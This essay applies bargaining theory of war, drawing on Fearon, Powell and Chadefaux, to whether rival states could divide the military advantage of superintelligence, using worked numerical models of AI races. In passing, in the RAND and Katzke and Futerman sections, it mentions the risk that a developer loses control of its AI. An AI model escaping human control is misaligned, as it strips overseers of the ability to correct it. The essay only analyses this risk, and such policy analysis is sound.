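# Whether the strategic advantages of advanced AI can be divided between rivals

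## What it means for a prize to be divisible in bargaining

Bargaining theory treats a dispute between states as a problem of division. Two rivals should usually be able to settle without a war if they can split what they both want, and a settlement is harder to find if they cannot. Two states could agree to split the income from a superintelligent AI system, much as they might split the revenue of an oil field under their common border. The question is whether they could also split the power that the system gives its owner over other states.

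Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI, and the calculations they perform. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Some writers expect that the first country to reach superintelligence will gain such a lead, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and that prospect could set off an arms race. Others doubt that any lead could be so large.

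A deal to share income is easier to write down than a deal to share power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out a bargain in which other states would accept a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms in exchange for the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs. This is benefit sharing, which spreads the gains but leaves the balance of power roughly where it was. Power sharing would transfer technology, capabilities or decision rights that change the balance. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a more ambitious deal, in which the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise prevail. Forethought acknowledges that a state that grew confident of taking most of the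 resources by breaking the deal would have a strong reason to break it.

### The cost of war and the bargaining range

War is a puzzle for this theory because both sides know before they start that fighting will use up lives and money, and often part of the thing in dispute. Whatever result the war would bring, both would do better to agree on it beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that any account of war between rational leaders must therefore show not only that a leader expected to gain from fighting, but also why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred.

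In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell models two states, A and B, disputing a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value whoever wins, so war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.2 of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.48, and B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.32, so both prefer a settlement to war when A's share is between 0.48 and 0.68. That interval is the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, equals the share of the prize that war would destroy.

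The width of the bargaining range does not depend on who is stronger. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, war would be worth 0.72 to A and 0.08 to B, and the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92. A stronger state can hold out for a larger share, but its strength alone does not remove the room for a deal. A bad starting position does not remove it either. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6, which makes war worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, but A holds only 0.3 of the territory. A would rather fight than keep that share, but B can offer 0.48 and keep 0.52, which is 0.2 more than B would get from a war.

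Fearon's own version gives each state a separate cost of war, cA and cB, so the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. In his example, two people have $100 to divide, and either can choose to fight for all of it, with even odds of winning and a cost of $20 to each. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

This result depends on three assumptions. The states know that there is some true probability that A would win, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither state is risk-seeking, so each likes a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. And the prize can be divided into shares of any size, so the parties can carry out any split in the range.

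If states dislike gambling, there can be a wide range of deals that both prefer to fighting, even where fighting destroys nothing. Forethought's numerical example of an AI deal relies on this. The United States and China start with 10 units of resources each. A state that gains a decisive strategic advantage ends with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each state values resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An even gamble between 10,000 and 1 is therefore worth the same as a certain 100 units, whereas an equal split gives each side 5,000. The equal split remains better for both until one side's chance of winning passes about 92 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that the future is a stock of resources two states can divide, and that each will keep its share.

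### Fearon's three explanations of war

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, something must stop states from settling inside it. Fearon offers three candidates.

Private information is one reason rivals may fail to agree on a division. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reason to bluff. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B, with different information, puts its own at 0.7. A then wants at least 0.48 and B wants at least 0.56, and no division of a prize worth 1 can satisfy both. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining how it meant to win, since that would have spoiled the plan. AI may make this problem worse. Satellites can show the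 size of a data centre, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that they reveal little about the algorithms running inside it.

Powell doubts that private information can fully explain war, because in the standard models a state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to concede it. But in 1939, the more the British government learned about Hitler's aims, the less willing it became to satisfy them. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, there was no way of accommodating him.

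Fearon's next candidate explanation for war is the commitment problem. Two states may both want a deal but fail to reach one because one of them will later have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon argues that this can happen when striking first brings a large advantage, when one side expects to grow much stronger, or when the disputed object is itself a source of strength. Powell traces all three cases to a shift in power too large and rapid for any believable concession to offset. Writers on AI have adopted this idea. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts games by Fearon and Powell to a state that may gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince its rival beforehand that it would not use the advantage against the rival's sovereignty.

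The last candidate is issue indivisibility, which means that the parties cannot split the disputed thing in any way that both prefer to fighting. If the territory in the worked example must go whole to one side, A's share can only be 1 or 0. The first is above the range and the second is below it, so one state or the other will fight.

Even then, the cost of war matters. In Fearon's version, B will give up the entire prize without a fight if p + cB reaches 1, which in this example means that war would cost B at least 0.4 of what the prize is worth to it. An indivisible prize leads to war only when the costs of fighting are small relative to the stakes, which is what Fearon's cost terms measure. Nuclear war would be very costly, but a government that expected to lose its independence along with the prize would also put the stakes very high.

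Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle lead states to war, but thinks real cases are rare. Most disputes between states have many dimensions, so they can be settled in many ways. States can also pay each other, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska, or link one dispute to another. Where an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties can take turns or draw lots. According to one account Fearon cites, Mafia families avoided internal wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

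Fearon acknowledges that states do not often behave like this. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, one ruling for three years and the other for one, but this would have broken so many conventions that no government could have got it accepted at home. Politics made the throne indivisible in practice, and Fearon suspects the same is true of most prizes that look indivisible. Some later scholars go further and argue that rivals make a territory indivisible by how they press their claims to it.

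### Powell's lottery

Fearon mentioned lotteries only briefly. Powell used them to show that indivisibility never closes the bargaining range at all.

Suppose again that nobody can divide the territory. War gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it and B a 40 per cent chance, but destroys a fifth of its value. If the two states drew lots at the same odds instead, A would expect 0.6 of the original value rather than 0.48, and B would expect 0.4 rather than 0.32. Any draw that gives A a chance between 0.48 and 0.68 is better than war for both sides. The bargaining range is the same as before, but measured in chances of getting the whole territory instead of shares of it.

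The argument also holds for more complicated fights. Any fight over an object ends with some probability that A has it, some probability that B has it, and some expected loss in each case. A lottery with the same probabilities and no losses is better for both states. The proof assumes that the two states agree on the probabilities, so it sets private information aside. It does not assume that they dislike risk, because even a state that enjoys gambling would prefer the same gamble without the losses.

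What keeps states from settling disputes in this way is the moment after the draw.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Split of 60 to 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lottery, before the draw | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lottery, after A wins | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery, after B wins | 0 | 1 |

A state that loses the draw gets nothing but still has an army. War is worth 0.32 to B and 0.48 to A, so whichever state loses would rather fight than accept the result, and each can foresee this in the other. Powell compares the situation to a contract dispute in which both parties would save money by going to arbitration instead of court. Arbitration gains them little unless it is binding, because the loser can otherwise ignore the ruling and sue anyway. Powell concludes that there are two rational explanations of war, not three, because indivisibility is a commitment problem.

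*Applications*, a 2023 introductory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, still lists indivisible goods as a cause of war, alongside uncertainty and shifting power. There is some reason to keep them on the list. The 60 to 40 split in the table enforces itself, because each side already holds more than it would get from a war, and neither gains by attacking as long as the odds of winning stay at 0.6. The lottery has the same value beforehand but collapses without enforcement. So Powell is right that a bargain exists whether or not the prize can be divided, but if it can't, the rivals have to rely on each other's word.

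The LessWrong essay follows Fearon in setting indivisibility aside, partly on the ground that rivals could draw lots. But drawing lots for the right to build superintelligence poses a serious problem, because the losing state would have to stand by while the winner built something that might leave the loser unable to object to anything. The loser's last chance to fight would come before the winner finished.

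### Three senses of "indivisible"

People who call AI supremacy indivisible may mean that nobody can physically split it, that the parts would be worth little, or that a split would not last. Each claim needs different evidence.

The simplest kind of indivisibility is physical, as with a throne that only one king can occupy. Little about AI is indivisible in this way. States can divide chips and revenue, and a trained model is a set of files that two owners can each copy. The clearest exception is coming first in a race to AGI or superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues observe at most one party could do. A treaty can't split first place between two states, but it could make first place matter less.

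A prize may also be easy to split but lose much of its value when split. Suppose A and B could halve the territory, but each half would be worth only 0.2 to its owner. Both would then prefer war, worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, to the even division. This violates Fearon's assumption that a certain half is at least as good as an even chance of the whole. Powell's lottery for the undivided prize would still be better for both than fighting, but the loser would again have reason to fight rather than accept the result.

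Strategic advantage could well lose its value when shared, because a lead is a difference between two sides. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from a policy institute, argues that superintelligence has no threshold that makes a state supreme just because it arrives a week early. Supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. If two states have equal capabilities, there is no gap, so neither has even half of a decisive strategic advantage. Whether that is a loss depends on what the states wanted. Parity is worth almost nothing to a government set on dominating its rival, but a government that mainly fears domination might value it nearly as much as supremacy, say at 0.9 if supremacy is worth 1. If both governments felt that way, parity would give each of them 0.9, while war could give supremacy to only one. Studying the technology alone therefore cannot settle whether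 AI power loses its value when shared, because the answer depends partly on governments' motives.

The remaining possibility is that states can split the prize into parts worth having, but the division will not hold. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The islands were easy to transfer, but the Finns refused because they feared that Stalin would use the advantage the islands gave him to press for more. Fearon notes that the obstacle in such a dispute is that a concession today strengthens the side that will make demands tomorrow, although to an outsider the dispute may seem to be over something indivisible.

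Fearon adds that bargaining over a source of strength breaks down in this way only if transferring the smallest piece that can change hands causes a large jump in one side's chances of winning. Where states can trade land in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the division so that neither ever gains enough to make war worthwhile. Compute can be divided chip by chip. If strategic power rises just as gradually with the number of chips, two rivals could keep adjusting their shares as both grew. But if at some point a modest addition would give one side a decisive lead, the division is safe only until one of them gets close to that point.

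## The view that AI supremacy cannot be shared

Some writers on AI think that there is such a point, and that one state could pass it while its rival was only a year or two behind. They accept that states could share the wealth from superintelligence, but not the military supremacy that would come with it. The fullest recent case is Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. The argument has four steps:

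1. AI that can improve AI turns a small lead into a large one.
2. A state with a large enough lead can disarm its rivals.
3. A state that can disarm its rivals can take whatever else it wants from them.
4. Half of supremacy is therefore worth little to either side.

### How a small lead could become decisive

The first step comes from Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In the past technology races that Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A lead of that size rarely matters much, because the follower catches up before the leader can do a great deal with it. But if AI progress became very fast, the leader could reach superintelligence within that time. A follower whose own systems had begun to improve rapidly by then could still be far behind.

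If AI progress speeds up, a rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If AI capabilities double every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If they double every month, the leader's are 64 times as capable.

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the advantage Aschenbrenner thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner adds that a lead of mere months could be decisive if AI improves itself quickly enough. But three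 months would equal 25 years of ordinary progress only if technology advanced a hundred times faster than usual, so the claim about months depends on a much stronger assumption than the claim about years.

In a reply to Katja Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks such a jump is unlikely. New technologies usually spread, partly because an inventor gains more by selling a useful technology than by hoarding it. Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a good argument against a small company taking over the world, but a weaker one against a superpower doing so, because a superpower already has a large share of the world's output and needs a much smaller jump. Christiano also expects countries at war to pool technology within coalitions until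 at most a handful of factions remain. Two hostile coalitions would fit that forecast, and they would still have to settle how to divide power.

The first step is hard to defend without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually, but later added a note saying that the argument contained a big mistake.

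Measurements of actual leads have not settled the matter. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that a Chinese model had reached roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a RAND study of how an early lead might reinforce itself through the economy, leaves open whether the DeepSeek episode means that the race tends towards balance or only that something temporarily blocked one route to dominance.

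More recent comparisons, such as those between open and closed models, are hard to use here because they often express a lead in months. If a lag falls from twelve months to six while progress more than doubles in speed, the gap in capability grows. Such comparisons also omit anything developers have built but not released. A shrinking lag is therefore some evidence against a runaway leader, but it does not refute Bostrom's mechanism.

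### From a lead to domination

Aschenbrenner thinks a leader in AI could disarm even a nuclear-armed rival by using better sensors to find its submarines and missile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage them, and missile defences to stop whatever the rival still launched. Critics reply that a nuclear power could still retaliate.

People often compare AI supremacy to the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, a comparison that readers of Katja Grace's summary argued over in the comments. Twice, a few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire, which suggests it was not luck. But European diseases killed many of their opponents, and large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish side, so the conquests are poor evidence of what better technology can do alone.

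A state could also disarm a country without gaining control of it. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. A more extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where a small group with stone-age technology has driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. However, the outside world has had little to gain from the island, as Mateusz partly concedes.

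These failures suggest that the third step exaggerates what a lead would bring, but they would not reassure a government whose rival had the lead. The coalition that beat Iraq in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power, yet Iraq still had to give up Kuwait. A state that could lose its army and its nuclear deterrent within days would have to give way on most things, even if its rival never tried to govern it. An occupier might also have means that earlier ones lacked. Aschenbrenner describes dictators using millions of AI-controlled robots to police their own populations, and such robots could presumably police an occupied country too.

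None of the four steps implies that AI supremacy is physically indivisible, like a throne. They support the other two senses of the word:

| Step | Sense of "indivisible" that it supports |
|---|---|
| A small lead grows into a large one | A split would not last, because a slight inequality would soon become a great one |
| A large lead disarms rivals | A split would not last, because the side that got ahead could end it by force |
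| The leader can take everything else | A split would not last, because the weaker side would keep its share only while the leader allowed it |
| Half of supremacy is worth little | The parts would lose their value |

The fourth step is the weakest, because a government that mainly fears domination may be content with parity. Aschenbrenner objects that in a close race, new weapons would keep upsetting deterrence and neither side could risk slowing down for safety. These are reasons to expect parity to be dangerous and short-lived, but a government could accept them and still prefer parity if it would last. Most of the case therefore depends on whether a division would last. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits, but only once it was clear that the United States would win and China had no better option.

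### RAND's race model

Game-theoretic models of the race often start from the assumption that there will be one winner. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. In the model, exactly one of them builds AGI.

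The country that builds AGI first gains A, and the other gains a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war between great powers and loss of control over the AI.

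A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both accelerate. Both prefer the first, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

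For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Shared cost c | Both hold back | One accelerates: faster country | One accelerates: slower country | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 each | 66 | 34 | 50 each |
| 30 | 60 each | 46 | 14 | 30 each |

When the shared cost is 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone, so an agreement to hold back would fail. When the shared cost is 30, a country would lose 14 by accelerating alone, so the agreement is stable as long as each side trusts the other to keep it.

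In another version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn money from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the countries earn more in the meantime if both hold back than if both race. The model keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round. If that chance rose as the technology matured, the threat would lose its force as AGI came closer.

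The two countries in this model choose only how fast to go and cannot bargain over the prize. The model assumes a single winner, so its result cannot be evidence that AGI is a single prize. The payoffs do show what sharing would achieve if it were possible. Suppose the winner had to hand over 20 of its 100, leaving the winner with 80 (A) and the loser with 40 (B). The gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8, and restraint would become stable even with a shared cost of 10. If A and B were equal, neither country would have any reason to race.

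### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes harsher assumptions and gets a bleaker result. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces something worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

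- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan sets S at about zero, arguing that the winner would dominate the loser in every field and end its sovereignty.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both players, so it does not affect a player's choice between leading and following, however large it is. Leading is better than following when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). The leader expects to profit only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which is usually much higher. Tan calls the interval between the two thresholds the suicide region, because players inside it deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

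Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, the AI has an even chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. Leading is better than following once V passes 20, but it is profitable only once V passes 120. If V is 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each player would rather lead. Doubling D, the cost of catastrophe, to 200 raises the upper threshold to 220 but leaves the lower one at 20, so the suicide region grows and nobody is deterred.

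Confidence in its own safety work makes the problem worse by giving a player more reason to deploy first. In this example, a player that thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent should deploy first if V is above zero.

This reasoning assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. If neither deployed, both would get nothing, which is better than losing 30. Tan leaves this possibility out because the model describes a race that is already under way, so the suicide region is a danger for players who can no longer stop together. Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins.

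The danger also exists only while the winner keeps most of the prize. If the follower got half, leading would have no advantage and the region would disappear. A smaller share does not necessarily narrow the region. In the example, giving the follower a quarter moves the thresholds to 40 and 160, which makes the region slightly wider than with no sharing. The region disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 45 per cent.

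Tan recommends windfall clauses, which are commitments to share the profits from AGI, along with a large deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. Windfall clauses do not address the reason for setting S near zero. If the loser expects to lose its sovereignty, a share of the profits is poor compensation, and the winner could stop paying at any time. Like Abraham and colleagues, Tan assumes that there would be only one winner and shows how governments would behave in that case.

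### Katzke and Futerman's reply

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this advantage is a reason not to race for superintelligence.

One danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the rival would hold back only if it did not understand what was happening or thought it had a good chance of winning the race itself. But a race that close would leave neither side time for safety. The leader could also lose control of its AI. Its advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too fast for others to keep up, and that would leave very little time to learn how to control it. Finally, whoever controlled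 a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against fellow citizens, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own, the United States will build. But if inspections convinced it that the chance of China building one was under 10 per cent, it would hold back by the same reasoning.

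Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. The payoffs have the same structure as in RAND's model when the shared cost is high. In the worked example above, where the gain from accelerating alone is 16, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability above 16/c, where c is the shared cost. That threshold is 53 per cent when c is 30 and 16 per cent when c is 100. So Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections don't need to be close to perfect if a race is dangerous enough.

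A defender of racing can answer that the prize may be as extreme as the danger. Suppose that the winner gets 200, the loser gets nothing, and a country that cheats wins 95 times out of 100. Even with a shared loss of 100, each side would need to be 90 per cent sure that the other would not cheat. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument by comparing arms treaties. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built more would still have faced retaliation. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, which would give a great advantage to the first state to break it.

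Katzke and Futerman think that cheating would be hard to hide, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that this could change if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed or if developers could spread training over many sites. They also assume that states care above all about their own survival. A government that wanted to dominate others might not prefer mutual restraint, and inspectors cannot determine a government's aims by counting its chips.

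Aschenbrenner proposes instead that the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years, which would let them pause for six months if they ran into safety problems. This lead would help prevent loss of control, but it would increase the danger of war, since China would have most reason to attack if it was clearly losing. Mateusz adds that the race could turn out badly even if superintelligence gave neither side a decisive advantage, because the two countries might end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons.

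Katzke and Futerman show that rivals might agree not to seek AI supremacy, but not that they could divide it. Such an agreement is possible even if supremacy cannot be divided. It would last only as long as each side could detect an attempt to build superintelligence early enough to respond.

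## The view that it can be shared but no promise to share is credible

Other writers think that rivals could divide AI power into shares worth having, but could not keep the division in place because of a commitment problem. If the United States and China agreed to keep their AI capabilities equal, each would know that the other might later pull ahead and take more than its share. The most dangerous time may therefore come before anyone has broken the agreement, while the side that expects to fall behind can still attack.

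### Buying off the side that is strong now

Powell models this by treating the prize as a yearly income worth 1. Either state can go to war to try to win all future income, but war permanently destroys a fraction d of it. The states cannot commit to how they will divide future income, and their chances of winning a war change over time.

If A and B from the earlier example fought now, A would win with probability 0.6 and the war would destroy 0.2 of the income, so fighting is worth 0.48 a year to A and 0.32 to B. B's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 next year and then stay there.

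1. A could get 0.48 a year by fighting now, so B has to offer A something at least as good.
2. B can pay part of this at once, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole year's income, 1.
3. From next year B could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so it will not settle for less. A can count on at most the remaining 0.44.
4. A therefore compares 0.48 a year from war with 1 this year and 0.44 a year afterwards.

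If A keeps the peace, it gains 0.52 this year and loses 0.04 in every later year. The gain covers 13 years of losses, so a government that thinks only a few years ahead would take the deal. A more patient government would fight if it valued each year's income at more than about 93 per cent of the previous year's.

If B gave A 0.5 a year for ever and kept 0.5, both states would do better than in a war, from which A expects 0.48 and B 0.32. But A knows that, from next year, B could demand 0.56.

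The general condition compares two quantities. One is the increase, from one period to the next, in what the rising side could get by fighting. The other is the bargaining surplus, which is everything the two sides have to divide minus what each could secure by fighting now. Bargaining fails if the increase is larger than the surplus. In symbols, let V be the value of all present and future income, let WA(t) and WB(t) be what A and B could secure by fighting at time t, and let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's income relative to this year's. If B is the rising side, bargaining fails when:

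δWB(t+1) − WB(t) > V − [WA(t) + WB(t)]

In the example, if the states are very patient, the increase is 0.56 − 0.32 = 0.24 a year. This is more than the surplus, which is 1 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.2 a year, so A attacks.

### How large a shift leads to war

For very patient states the condition is simpler. The declining side fights if Δ, the rise in the other side's chance of winning, is greater than d/(1 − d).

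| Share of the prize that war destroys (d) | The declining side fights if the odds shift by more than |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1, which is impossible |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured what a war over AI would destroy. When d is 0.2, a rise in B's chance from 0.4 to 0.7 is enough to make A attack, but a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 is not. When d is 0.02, as it might be for a limited attack such as a cyberattack on a data centre, almost any noticeable shift is enough. When d is 0.5, no shift is enough, because even if B became certain to win, it could get only half of the income by fighting and so would let A keep the other half.

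The low figure probably exaggerates how tempting a limited attack would be. In Powell's model a war eliminates one side and settles the dispute for good, but a cyberattack does neither. If it delays a rival's project by six months, the attacker keeps the existing balance of power for that long and then faces the same decision again. By then the rival may have better defences or may have retaliated.

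The high figure may be too reassuring for a different reason. Powell's formula uses the same d for a war now and a war after the shift, but a decisive strategic advantage would make the later war much less destructive for the side that had it. Suppose that a war now would destroy half of the income, so that fighting is worth only 0.3 a year to A, but that B will soon be able to win for certain while destroying only 0.05. B could then claim 0.95 and leave A with 0.05, so a patient A would fight now despite the destruction. In this case, the size of the shift in odds matters less than whether AI would let one side win with little destruction, which depends largely on whether its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

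Powell's basic model also assumes that both states know how far the odds will shift and when. With AI they would have to guess, and a state might attack to prevent a shift that was never going to happen, or do nothing about a shift that was coming. The model treats each state as a single decision-maker. In an extension, a ruling faction can choose war even though the country as a whole would gain from a settlement, because winning would improve the faction's chances of staying in power.

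A shift can also come from the advantage of striking first. A state that negotiates instead of attacking lets its rival attack first, which moves the odds in the rival's favour. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and being attacked lowers it by f, patient states fight when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. If d is 0.2, they fight when f is above 0.125. Two rivals with most of their AI chips in a few exposed buildings might be in this position even if neither was catching up with the other.

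### When every concession strengthens the rival

In the example, B grows stronger whatever A does. An agreement to share AI would also shift power by itself, because chips and trained models strengthen whoever receives them. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyses this kind of bargain, using the case of territory.

In each round of Fearon's model, one state announces a new division of the territory and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each state held in the previous round. Finland fought in 1939 rather than give up a source of strength, but Fearon found that a state in the model would not, provided that small transfers change the odds only slightly and the earlier assumptions about risk and divisibility hold.

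The state making demands can always find one small enough for its rival to accept. By accepting, the rival avoids the damage of war and enjoys what it still holds for another round. The more the rival cares about the future, the smaller each demand has to be. Thomas Schelling called this "salami tactics" because the stronger side takes its gains one thin slice at a time.

Repeated demands for concessions may end in a stable division or continue until the weaker side has almost nothing, depending on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. Suppose two states are dividing compute, A has 55 per cent of it, and war would destroy a fifth of its value. If this share gives A a 55 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 0.44 of the total value to A and 0.36 to B, so both would rather keep what they have. But if it gives A a 90 per cent chance, war is worth 0.72 to A and only 0.08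 to B. A can demand more, B will give way, and A will then be stronger still. In Fearon's model, the weaker state can eventually lose everything, because near the end it would rather surrender its sovereignty than fight a war it is almost sure to lose.

Fearon's result is therefore only partly reassuring about AI. If a small lead in compute brings a large military advantage, rivals might avoid war but still not share power for long. Even a government that saw where its concessions were leading would never reach a point where fighting was clearly better than making another concession.

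Sudden jumps in the odds remain the exception, and how large they must be to cause war depends on the model. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can be enough if the states are patient, because the one-off cost of a war is tiny compared with an endless stream of income. Powell reworks the model so that war destroys a fixed fraction, d, of all future income. A small jump can still cause war if the dissatisfied state sets the terms. If the other state sets them, it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, which partly makes up for its loss of power. The jump must then exceed d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when d is 0.2, to cause war.

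The risk of sharing also depends on whether the transfer can be gradual. Fearon points out that if the stakes can be divided only into discrete pieces, patient states may refuse to concede even the smallest one, which leads either to a frozen status quo or to war. States could transfer chips in monthly batches and stop if something went wrong, but a copy of a leading AI model arrives all at once and the giver cannot take it back. If a single model could shift the balance of power, agreeing to share it would be much riskier than agreeing to share chips.

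### Bargaining over power itself

In Powell's example, B could prevent the war by agreeing to limit how strong it becomes. Suppose it gave up enough weapons that its chance of winning rose to 0.6 instead of 0.7. A could then count on 0.52 a year, more than the 0.48 it would get by fighting. B would get at least 0.48 a year instead of the 0.32 it would get from war.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states would ever fail to make such an offer. In the model, two states negotiate twice, and each offer covers both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. When the states can trade both, they never fight, however large or rapid the expected shift in power. If rivals do go to war over a shift in power, bargaining over power itself must have been impossible or too costly.

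States have often made bargains of this kind. In 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and in 1987 it agreed with the United States to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But a concession of power reassures a rival only for as long as it would take to reverse, and other examples in the paper are less encouraging. France pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on it four days later. The Treaty of Versailles demilitarised the Rhineland after the First World War, but German troops returned in 1936.

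Chadefaux names third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility as obstacles. In the basic model, military resources do not make a state richer and wealth does not make it stronger. That simplification is reasonable for cannons but poor for compute, because the same data centre can be used to earn money and to design weapons. A state that gave up compute to reassure its rival would also lose income, and it would lose more as AI became more valuable to the economy.

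Third parties complicate the bargain because a state that weakens itself to reassure one rival is also weaker against all the others. If China limited its AI to satisfy the United States, it would also have to consider Russia and India. Chadefaux also shows that Fearon's peaceful result depends on both states valuing the future equally. Bargaining can fail if one is more patient, as might happen if one government faces an election and the other expects to rule for decades.

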